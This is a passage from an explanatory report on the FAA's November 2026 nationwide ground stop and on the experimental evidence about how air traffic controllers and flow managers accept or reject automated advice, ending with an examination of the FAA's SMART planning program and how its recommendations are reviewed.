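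Most likely, the Command Center's staff saw the need for a stop and issued it, and Duffy approved it just before or as they did so. His approval would still have mattered, because a manager who is about to strand a million people will probably act sooner if the secretary has promised to support the decision.

The timing is also slightly unclear. The FAA puts the stop at about 3:30 p.m., and CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* puts the announcement at 3:36. WOKV's timeline puts the start of the instability at 3:36 and the order at 3:54, which means the decision took 18 minutes. The FAA may have given the order by telephone first and sent the written notice later. If the FAA's time is right, the trouble must have started before 3:36, and we don't know how long managers watched it.

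Some of their information was also wrong. At 4:16 p.m., Duffy announced a communication problem at all en route centres, but the FAA later counted 17 of 22 as affected. The difference would hardly have changed the decision. Most flights longer than about an hour need at least two centres, and if the five stable centres had been scattered at random, both centres would have been stable in only 10 of the 231 possible pairs, or about 4%.

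#### What the stop cost

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, but said the stop did not directly cause all of them. Cancellations passed 18,000 over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). At least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Traffic Control Outage Explained*. That is nearly a quarter of the number in the air when the stop began, although some diverted flights may have been arriving from abroad.

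News reports often put the number of passengers affected at more than 1.5 million. That figure matches the data company Cirium's estimate of how many people were booked on the roughly 11,000 flights due to leave after 4 p.m., so it may include people who travelled later that night.

No official estimate of the cost has appeared. The UK failure of 2023 cost roughly £107 to £143 per affected passenger. At the same rate, the cost for 1.5 million passengers would be £160 million to £215 million. The cost to airlines could be lower, because American law requires less care for stranded passengers than British law does.

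With a figure like this, it is possible to ask how dangerous the situation had to be. Let $C$ be the cost of the stop, $L$ the cost of a collision, and $q$ the amount by which the stop reduces the chance of one. On cost alone, stopping is worthwhile when

$$qL > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the stop costs £200 million and a collision would cost £3 billion (an invented figure), the stop is worth its cost only if $q$ exceeds about one in 15. That is a very large risk by the standards of air travel, and no regulator would wait for it, because passengers expect a level of safety that doesn't depend on what a delay costs. At the other extreme, anyone who took Duffy's test literally would ground aircraft every day, because nobody is ever 100% sure that flying is safe.

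The calculation also treats the disruption from a stop as fixed, although it grows the longer the stop lasts. The flight-tracking company FlightAware had counted 3,719 cancellations by 7 p.m. and about 9,159 by the end of the day, so around 60% came after 7 p.m. If managers had recognised the stop as a mistake and lifted it after half an hour, it would have caused a small fraction of the total disruption. If they had wrongly kept traffic moving, they might not have had a chance to correct the mistake.

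### Could a rule have stopped traffic in 2026?

A rule would have had a better chance here than in 2001, because the FAA can count the centres that lose radio or radar. Suppose each of the 22 centres has a 1% chance of a significant fault in any given hour, independently of the others. (The 1% is invented.) The chance that at least $k$ of them have one in the same hour is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{22}\binom{22}{j}(0.01)^j(0.99)^{22-j}.$$

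| Centres needed to trigger a stop | How often unrelated faults would trigger it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Every two days |
| 3 | Every month |
| 4 | About every two years |
| 5 | About every 50 years |

With a threshold of five, unrelated faults would very rarely cause a false alarm, and the 17 centres affected on 13 November would easily have exceeded the threshold. The rule might even have triggered before the person acted, if several centres were having problems while managers were still answering telephones.

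But faults often have a common cause, and the right response depends on what it is. On 21 September 2026, a severed cable in New Jersey cut both the main and backup circuits at a regional radar facility. The FAA stopped traffic across the north-east for several hours, while flights continued in other regions. From a count of affected facilities alone, a manager couldn't distinguish a fault that stays in one place, such as a damaged cable, from a flood that is still spreading. The manager could do so by noticing that new centres kept calling.

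The rule also needs a definition of "significant fault". In 2026, radios and radar feeds failed intermittently, so a strict definition might have missed a centre whose frequencies worked for 50 seconds of every minute, while a loose one would count routine glitches. As in the UK failure, the program would be reliable only for inputs its programmers had anticipated.

A sensible compromise would be an automatic stop that expires after 30 minutes, like the stops that local facilities may order, unless the national operations manager extends it. That would limit the disruption from a false alarm and give staff time to find out what is happening. But it would be dangerous if the stop expired during a lull in the flood, so the manager would need the power to extend it without proving that the fault still existed.

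Restarting flights is harder to automate. At 8:15 p.m. the FAA had reason to believe the network would stay up, because L3Harris had blocked the two sites producing the excess traffic. A rule that checked only whether the radios worked could have released the waiting flights during any temporary recovery before then, while the router in El Dorado was still connected.

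## Experiments on accepting and rejecting automated advice

Nationwide orders like those of 2001, 2025 and 2026 are rare. Far more often, a program proposes a route, a flow measure or a way to keep two aircraft apart, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. That person may show automation bias, which is accepting bad advice because a machine gave it, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice for the same reason. Complacency, a drop in attention, often leads to automation bias.

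Most of the aviation experiments have tested controllers, who have seconds or minutes to act. Flow managers usually have between half an hour and a day, and they can telephone a colleague, so results from controllers may not apply to them. The experiments also rely on simulators. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no operational system automates controllers' decisions, despite half a century of research.

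### When a conflict detector misses something

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of coming conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called free flight, in which pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

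The second result doesn't mean that controllers would be safer without the aid. Suppose that controllers working alone miss 20 conflicts in 1,000, and that the aid misses 10. If controllers act on every warning but catch only half of the conflicts that the aid misses, five get past both of them. The controllers have become much worse at noticing conflicts for themselves, yet the total number missed has fallen from 20 to five. (These numbers are invented.)

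The amount of automation also matters. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment in which Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had been using higher levels of it were less able to detect collisions. She blamed over-reliance, which makes it "hard for the operator to take back control". Working controllers might recover better than people who had just learned to use a simulator.

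Two mechanisms could produce these results. One is lower vigilance. After someone has checked 500 warnings and found them all correct, checking starts to look like wasted effort. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found evidence for this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), where people detected more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

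The other mechanism is that controllers lose their mental picture of the traffic. They remember where an aircraft is going and why when they have just turned it themselves, but may have to work that out after watching a program turn it. A louder alarm would not restore this picture, although it would help with vigilance.

Flow managers have more time than controllers to rebuild their picture of the traffic, so losing it should do less harm. Complacency could be harder to correct in their job, because feedback is slower and less clear. A controller soon sees two aircraft converging on the radar, but a poor flow measure may show up two hours later as a full holding pattern. By then the weather may have changed too, so the manager can't easily tell whether the advice was bad.

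### Controllers judge their own solutions

Controllers also turn down advice that would have worked. The European project MUFASA studied whether they would accept advice more readily if it matched what they would have done themselves. The project called this similarity "strategic conformance", according to Leonardo Times, a magazine from Delft's aerospace students.

*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) tested whether controllers would accept automated advice that matched their own way of solving conflicts. Hilburn and colleagues recorded 16 controllers solving conflicts, then disguised the same traffic so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it. The simulator presented either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one, in both cases as advice from a machine. Controllers accepted their own solutions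 more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, according to *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues).

This is good evidence that controllers reject some advice because it differs from their own method, since a qualified person had produced all the advice. The preference may be rational, because whoever accepts a solution has to monitor it afterwards, and an unfamiliar plan is harder to monitor.

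A flow manager could react in the same way to a plan from a program such as Regulation Zero. A manager who would normally cap traffic in the busy sector may distrust a proposal to delay a few flights two countries away, even if the delays would remove more overload. Nobody has run the replay experiment with flow managers, and they may be more used to seeing colleagues choose different measures.

### Matching and explaining the advice

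A later European project, MAHALO, tested whether a program could learn a controller's preferences and whether explaining its advice would help. Westin and colleagues ran the experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back to supervise a program that did the routine work and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The researchers varied two things:

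- **The source of the advice.** Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice followed the habits of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice ignored human habits and aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the route.
- **The explanation.** The screen showed the proposed heading alone, or added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, or added both the diagram and a sentence giving the separation that the program was aiming for.

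Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios. The table shows which advice controllers agreed with most.

| Trial and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised advice ahead of personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised advice ahead of group |
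| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group advice ahead of optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but did worse than optimised advice in one of the Italian scenarios. One reason is that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. The researchers didn't have enough data to train a separate model for each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way every time.

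The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and asked for a small turn, while in Sweden it came later and kept the aircraft much further apart. Controllers who accept a turn can still adjust it, and the size of the adjustment shows how much they disagreed. In the first Italian scenario, they changed the resulting separation by an average of 0.54 miles for optimised advice and 1.62 miles for personal advice. In the first Swedish scenario, the averages were 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 miles for personal advice, although the pairwise differences in that scenario were not statistically significant.

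Explanations had no consistent effect, though acceptance tended to be lower when controllers saw more explanation. The researchers interpret this as a sign that explanations help people notice that they disagree. In the second Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual separation was close to the program's typically left the program's separation unchanged, while those whose usual separation was further from it typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

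This interpretation is plausible, but the statistics behind it are fairly weak. If the researchers compared the two groups on all seven measures, in four scenarios and at three levels of explanation, they made 84 comparisons. About four of those would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, including one in the opposite direction.

MAHALO's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is also stronger than its mixed results support. Acceptance is a benefit only when the advice is sound. An explanation that leads a controller to reject a bad turn is useful but lowers the acceptance rate, so a designer who measures success by that rate could remove the most useful explanations.

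### Experiments on flow tasks

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports an experiment with a task closer to flow management, although the 16 volunteers from an FAA research centre had no experience in that field. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. They chose among six open routes, each with a score for weather, congestion and delay. In most scenarios, a program recommended one or three of the routes.

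The score was the kind of objective that real schedulers use, and the researchers set its weights with advice from flow experts. The penalty was 14 points for an extra aircraft in the participant's own centre, nine for one in the neighbouring centre, and 7.4 for a minute of delay. Participants also had to watch a traffic display and answer messages, and the researchers raised the workload by making the messages more frequent.

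Participants scored higher with good recommendations and lower under a heavy workload. Poor recommendations lowered scores most when the workload was heavy, because checking another route took three seconds, which participants could spare only when the workload was light. The effects were small, with average scores differing by less than 5% between good and poor recommendations and between light and heavy workloads.

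The poor advice wasn't dangerous. When the program recommended a single route, its worst choice was the third best of the six. The experiment therefore shows how people handle mediocre advice, but not how often they would catch advice that overloads a sector.

Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating their reliance on the program at 6.48 on a ten-point scale when it was good and 4.11 when it was poor. The study also reports that they relied on it more when they were busy, but the averages were 5.16 and 5.14, a difference too small to matter.

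#### Trials with working flow managers

The European TAPAS project tested AI advice for flow managers and air traffic controllers, with staff from the Spanish air traffic control provider ENAIRE. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day exercise for each job. Flow managers used a program that looked for overloads around Madrid a day ahead and proposed delays and flight-level caps to address them all together. Controllers used one that looked for conflicts ten minutes ahead. At the middle level of automation, the program proposed actions and the person decided, while at the highest level the program acted and the person monitored it.

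The flow managers considered the highest level feasible and wanted few explanations, as long as the program worked. Valle and colleagues connect this to CASA, which flow managers already trust as a "black box" because it solves their overloads. The controllers had mixed views of the highest level and generally expected that people who only monitored would lose the skill to take over.

Flow managers complained that at the middle level they had to accept or reject the whole plan, so a manager who objected to one measure in one sector would also have to discard sound measures everywhere else. They asked to see the effects by sector instead of by flight, and they wanted assurance that the program didn't favour particular airlines or countries.

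The controllers in TAPAS tended to accept solutions that worked, even when they would have chosen different ones. This is hard to reconcile with the replay experiment. But Valle and colleagues relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion, and people can overestimate how open they are to unfamiliar advice.

*TAPAS*, a summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that funded the project, concludes that controllers need to understand AI solutions more deeply than people in less safety-critical jobs do. However, the controllers had little time for explanations during the simulation. Both findings can hold if controllers get most of that understanding in training, which is when Valle and colleagues found that users wanted explanations.

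*Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) reports the most recent trial with flow managers. The trial tested ASTRA, a program that predicts unusually complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes changes to flights' level, speed or direction. Flow managers, controllers and supervisors used it in simulations. Its advice reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety, and in most cases saved fuel. These benefits came from following good advice, so they don't show how often a flow manager would have caught bad advice.

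### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for people. Her argument, which drew largely on industrial plants, runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including whatever the designers didn't foresee.
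2. Much of what remains is monitoring, and even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who was once an expert may be out of practice.
4. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal work and an up-to-date picture of the process.
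5. If the designers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. The 2023 UK air traffic control failure partly fits this conclusion, because staff at Prestwick had not been trained to enter complete flight plans by hand.

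One reply is to automate less of the decision. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at dealing with failures, especially once it went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. This supports Bainbridge and suggests limiting automation to analysis. A flow program could predict overloads and let a person choose the measure, although that would give up much of what Regulation Zero offers.

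Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the problem is so general. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they argued that the pattern comes from simple laboratory tasks, and they did not find it in realistic simulations with nuclear plant operators. The TAPAS trials give this view a little support, because when the researchers made the program malfunction at the highest level of automation, the controller noticed and took over every time. But Valle and colleagues had expected this, because the controllers were well trained. Bainbridge's warning, by contrast, is about people who have spent years only monitoring.

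Skills also fade unevenly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots. They could still fly by hand reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what had failed. Flow managers' work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these, so the result is worrying even though it comes from pilots.

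Bainbridge, who did not oppose automation, proposed regular practice on the real system or in a simulator. A manager who practises on live traffic by designing a plan by hand may produce more delay that day than the program would have. A simulator avoids that risk, but someone has to write scenarios that include failures nobody expects.

### A reviewer and 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. A reviewer rejects seven of the unsafe ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. The reviewer therefore accepts three unsafe recommendations, and only seven of the 106 rejections are needed.

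In general, let $U$ be the number of unsafe recommendations and $S$ the number of sound ones. If the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the unsafe ones and rejects a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

$$\text{unsafe ones accepted} = U(1-c), \qquad \text{share of rejections needed} = \frac{Uc}{Uc+Sf}.$$

The table varies the reviewer's workload and the program's error rate.

| Situation | Unsafe | Caught | Accepted by mistake | Sound but rejected | Share of rejections needed |
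|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 6.6% |
| Busy reviewer who accepts most advice | 10 | 4 | 6 | 33 | 10.8% |
| Busy reviewer who falls back on familiar methods | 10 | 8 | 2 | 297 | 2.6% |
| Worse program, same reviewer | 50 | 35 | 15 | 95 | 26.9% |
| Better program, complacent reviewer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 4.8% |

The share of rejections that were needed is a poor measure of the reviewer's performance. It rises when a busy reviewer accepts more advice, even though that includes twice as many unsafe recommendations. It rises further when the program gets worse. A supervisor who saw that 93% of rejections were unnecessary might tell the reviewer to reject less, which could make the system more dangerous.

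Compared with the original case, the busy reviewer who accepts most advice makes 66 fewer needless rejections but accepts three more unsafe recommendations. This is an improvement only if accepting one unsafe recommendation does less harm than 22 needless rejections. In flow management, a needless rejection might add some delay. An unsafe measure might overload a sector, though controllers would still have a chance to keep the aircraft apart.

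Reviewer complacency can also offset the benefit of a better program. If a reviewer catches seven of a program's 10 errors, three get through. If a new program makes only five errors but the reviewer relaxes and catches just one, four get through. The reviewer has to catch at least two of the five for the new program to be no worse than the old one. If the new program made three errors or fewer, complacency could not make the result worse than the original, even if the reviewer caught none.

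Adding a second reviewer who also misses 30% of unsafe recommendations would reduce the number missed from three to about one, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because two people who look at the same screen and had the same training are likely to miss the same things, much as NATS's backup computer failed on the same flight plan as the main one. If one objection were enough to reject a recommendation, the two reviewers would also reject about 188 sound ones between them.

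A real flow manager doesn't see this table, because nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have worked. The manager may therefore never learn which of the 106 rejections were mistakes.

### Designs with measured benefits, and designs without

Telling people where a program fails is the intervention with the best support from a traffic flow task. In the rerouting experiment by Woroch and colleagues, the quality of the advice depended on the direction of the flights and on which of two algorithms produced it. Half of the participants saw three extra slides explaining this and kept a reference card. The two halves scored about the same under a light workload, but the informed participants did better under a heavy one, presumably because they knew when checking was worth the time. With only eight people in each half, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

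When the program was good, participants scored higher if it recommended one route than if it recommended three, but the number of recommendations made no clear difference when the program was poor. The controllers in TAPAS also said they would prefer to see one solution by default, with the option to look for more.

Giving people a reliability figure can backfire. Woroch and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants, knowing that an aid was right about 80% of the time, agreed with it about 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and people choose at random when to agree, they will be right in

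$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$$

of cases, while always agreeing would make them right in 80%. Verbal labels such as "possible" and "likely" have done better in some tests of alarms, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of imperfect conflict alerts, calls for more research on their benefits.

The evidence for interactive training is weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, gave the rerouting task to eight more novices who had only read the training slides. The earlier participants, who had practised as they learned, did better on the first practice scenario but not on the rerouting task. A comparison this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and it can't show whether practice would preserve a flow manager's skill over several years.

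Several other designs are sensible but have no comparable measurements behind them:

- **Clear choices and authority.** *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that controllers should be able to accept, modify or override each recommendation, and that supervisors should decide whether to switch the system off. A modify option would have answered the flow managers' complaint about all-or-nothing plans.
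- **Protecting expertise.** *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends this, along with training on the strengths and limits of AI tools and continuous monitoring of how they perform.
- **Warnings of malfunction.** The controllers in TAPAS wanted the program to alert them when it wasn't working properly. This would help with faults that the program can detect, but not with advice that is wrong and looks normal.

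*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, gives a reason to expect the training to help. Controllers already work safely with imperfect tools because they know from experience and from colleagues where each tool is unreliable and how to work around it. They would not yet have this shared knowledge about a new AI tool, and an update could make some of what they learn obsolete.

An experiment outside air traffic control suggests how to test these designs on flow managers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft. They gave a first answer, saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst, given with high or low confidence, and then answered again. Some of the advice was wrong. Recording the first answer lets researchers distinguish people who already agreed with bad advice from those who abandoned a correct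 answer because of it. A flow manager could likewise choose a measure before seeing the program's proposal, which would also provide some of the practice that Bainbridge recommended.

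## The FAA's SMART system, 2026

Since 21 September 2026, an AI program has been advising American flow managers on real flights, whereas most of the experiments on automated advice took place in simulators. The FAA calls the program Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It forecasts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends changes to flights before they depart. FAA staff can reject any recommendation, but the agency hasn't published how often they do.

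### What the program does

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on shift. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART forecasts congestion and suggests routes, departure times and arrival times. Because arrival times determine landing order, SMART in effect advises on that too.

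In terms of the scheduling formula, SMART predicts both the demand $n_{r,t}$ and the capacity $C_{r,t}$, then proposes changes to the schedule $x$. Flow managers have traditionally judged capacity themselves, and a wrong capacity forecast could mislead them even if the proposed schedule fits that forecast. In its public descriptions, the FAA promises less delay and lower fuel use but doesn't give the objective. It doesn't say how SMART weighs minutes of delay against gallons of fuel, or whether the system would delay one airline's flight to help two of another's.

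Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive AI and machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that House Democrats had worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". A forecasting program won't make up a weather report, but it can still be badly wrong about a storm unlike those in its data.

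SMART's developer is Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company that already sells airlines a similar tool, Flyways, which helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers plan routes. Daleo's *Get SMART* reports ASI's claim that it manages more than 40% of US air traffic. "Manages" overstates what a planning tool does, but the company does have experience with real flights. ASI also now advises both the airlines and the FAA, which rations airspace among them. An airline that doesn't buy Flyways could reasonably ask whether SMART and Flyways recommend the same routes, and whether that helps Flyways customers.

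ASI beat Palantir and Thales to the FAA contract, which is worth about $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced on 22 June that the contract covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the future main system of the Command Center. FMDS is still in development, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has said that SMART was a part the agency could test with airlines in the meantime. According to The Air Current, Bedford led the SMART project personally.

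The FAA began limited SMART operations on 21 September with flights at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Accounts of the first tasks differ. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reported a plan to start by rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather. At the launch, Bedford instead described "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advisories to the Command Center, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

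### From recommendation to decision

The FAA described the review process in its statement of 10 November. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, give the same sequence:

1. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington study the program's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
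2. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.

Neither account explains whether the Command Center can drop a recommendation, but its ordinary authority over flow measures suggests that it can.

In some accounts, SMART's recommendations go to controllers. Davis writes that the SMART centre reviews recommendations before controllers receive them, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has described SMART as "additional tools for controllers". The FAA's own wording suggests that managers are the ones who decide. Its launch statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, gives the choice to "local leadership at air traffic control facilities", while the fact sheet makes controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. ASI's chief executive,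 Phillip Buckendorf, also named traffic managers as the users in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, and said that "the machine never makes a decision".

A manager accepts a new route, and a controller clears the aircraft to fly it. The controller can still refuse if another aircraft is in the way, but that is part of the controller's normal authority to keep aircraft separated, not a review of SMART's advice.

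Some of the advice goes to airlines instead. In October, Bedford said the FAA would use SMART to give airlines recommendations "on their own schedules", according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that on 1 December he told a House subcommittee the FAA was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they file. If an airline changes its plan before filing it, the airline makes that decision.

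Bedford denies that he wants to "nationalise" airline schedules, but airlines may still wonder how voluntary the advice will remain. Earlier in the year he told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want", according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

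The FAA's public statements about SMART don't cover disagreements between centres over a suggested route. For example, if SMART proposed a different route from Boston to Washington, New York's centre might accept it while Washington's centre refused because one of its sectors was short of staff. The Command Center could presumably use its normal authority to turn the suggestion into a measure that Washington has to follow. Local managers would then have a right to refuse the advice but not the measure based on it.

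### What reviewers can see, and for how long

The specialists in Washington have the combined data and SMART's displays. Local managers know things that may not be in any of the 200 streams, such as which controllers are still learning a sector, but the FAA hasn't said how much of SMART's forecast they can see. The FAA promises a "single shared real-time picture" in its fact sheet, while Bedford told the subcommittee that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. Both statements can be true if managers open SMART on another screen, but the FAA hasn't said whether they do or whether they receive only the recommendation.

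A manager who receives only a route can judge whether the sector has room for another aircraft, but not whether the storm will be where SMART predicts. Washington would then check the forecast and the facility would check local conditions, which is still better than having two people review the same information.

The FAA has published no time limits for the reviews. Advice about next week's schedule leaves plenty of time, but a reroute around a moving storm may not. Suppose a flight leaves the gate in 45 minutes and the airline needs 25 of them to change the fuel load and file a new plan. If the specialists take eight minutes and the Command Center takes seven, the local manager has five. (These numbers are invented.)

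The reviewers probably weren't very busy during the Washington trial. The FAA reports 180 reroutes in the 50 days to 10 November, or fewer than four a day. If each of the 22 centres produced reroutes at the same rate, there would be 79 a day, or one every 18 minutes around the clock. The specialists would have to review more than that, because the 180 don't include rejected recommendations. Storms would also bring many recommendations at once. In the rerouting experiment by Woroch and colleagues, people checked poor advice less well under a heavy workload.

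The FAA has not said whether it records refusals of SMART's recommendations. A useful record would have to cover every stage of review. Suppose SMART recommended 1,000 reroutes, of which the specialists forwarded 400, the Command Center passed on 300 and local managers accepted 180. The acceptance rate would be 60% at the facilities but 18% overall. Anyone who saw only the 60% figure would think that staff trusted SMART, even though the specialists had rejected most of its recommendations. The FAA would also need to record the reason for each refusal and what happened to the flight afterwards to tell good refusals from bad ones.

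### What 180 reroutes amount to

According to the FAA, the 180 rerouted flights saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The totals are

$$180\times10 = 1{,}800\text{ minutes} = 30\text{ hours}, \qquad 180\times80 = 14{,}400\text{ gallons},$$

or 36 minutes and just under 290 gallons a day. The two averages are compatible. Eighty gallons in ten minutes is 480 gallons an hour, roughly what a regional jet burns in cruise and well below the figure for a Boeing 737. Many of the flights may have been regional jets, or the aircraft may have saved some of the time on the ground.

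This is a small return on a contract that averages about $200,000 a day. If a saved minute is worth $100 including fuel (an invented figure), SMART would have to save 2,000 minutes a day to cover the cost. That would take 200 reroutes a day at the same average saving, compared with 3.6 a day in the trial. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the contract also pays for FMDS and the trial covered only three airports. Two hundred flights would be a tiny share of daily US traffic.

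A more serious problem is the baseline. The FAA can time the route that an aircraft flew, but it has to estimate how long the original route would have taken. If that estimate comes from the same forecast that SMART used to choose the reroute, the savings will tend to look too large. Suppose a program compares 3,300 possible reroutes, none of which would actually save any time. Its estimates contain random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five minutes. If it recommends only the reroutes that appear to save more than eight minutes, then

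$$3{,}300\times P(Z>1.6)\approx 180, \qquad 5\times E[Z\mid Z>1.6]\approx 10,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The program would report 180 reroutes with an average saving of ten minutes, and it would have saved nothing. This is an extreme case, and ASI's forecasts are almost certainly much better than that. But the FAA hasn't explained its baseline, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ten minutes comes from this effect.

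The figures also leave out the effects on other flights. A rerouted flight that reaches a busy airport early may only change the order of the landing queue, like the organ flight in the Gatwick example, making the total saving zero. At a quiet hour, the whole ten minutes is a gain. Moving a flight out of a crowded sector could also reduce delay for the flights that remain, in which case the FAA's figure is too low. The average also doesn't show how the savings are distributed. It would be the same if 18 flights saved 100 minutes each and the other 162 saved nothing.

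#### A trial that would fit in three weeks

The FAA could answer part of this with a randomised trial. Each time the reviewers approved a reroute, a computer would randomly assign the flight to the new route or its original one. Withholding the advice would be safe, because the flight would operate as it would have without SMART.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of $\delta$ minutes at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

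$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

flights in each group. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of flights' times, measured against their schedules. If $\sigma$ is 15 minutes (an invented figure) and $\delta$ is 10, each group needs about 36 flights. At 3.6 approved reroutes a day, the trial would take 20 days and sacrifice about six hours of savings.

It would not measure the effect on other flights. To measure that, the FAA would have to compare whole days with and without SMART, and a saving of 36 minutes a day would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in delay at three large airports. The wider rollout may affect enough flights for a difference to show up.

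### Airlines took part, but the controllers' union did not

Airlines have supported SMART from the start. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said his airline was "actively engaged in the development process", according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. United's Scott Kirby thought it could do more to reduce delays and cancellations than anything in decades "if it works as we think it can", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. Airlines know a great deal about the costs of bad routes, but they also have a financial interest in SMART because they stand to save money on fuel.

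The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and therefore declined to judge the program's effect on its members. Its lack of involvement is not evidence that SMART's advice is unsafe. But controllers have to handle whatever traffic a flow plan sends them, even if SMART's users are traffic managers. They also know which routes look sensible on a map but cause trouble in practice, and that knowledge would have been useful during the design.

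Training is also in dispute. In an October letter quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, lawmakers claimed that frontline safety workers had heard of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". Davis reports that officials claim employees were trained before the nationwide expansion. Officials may mean the specialists in the SMART centre while the lawmakers mean staff at local facilities, or the FAA may have trained more people after the launch. The FAA could clear this up by publishing how many people in each job it trained, and for how long.

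### The dispute over testing

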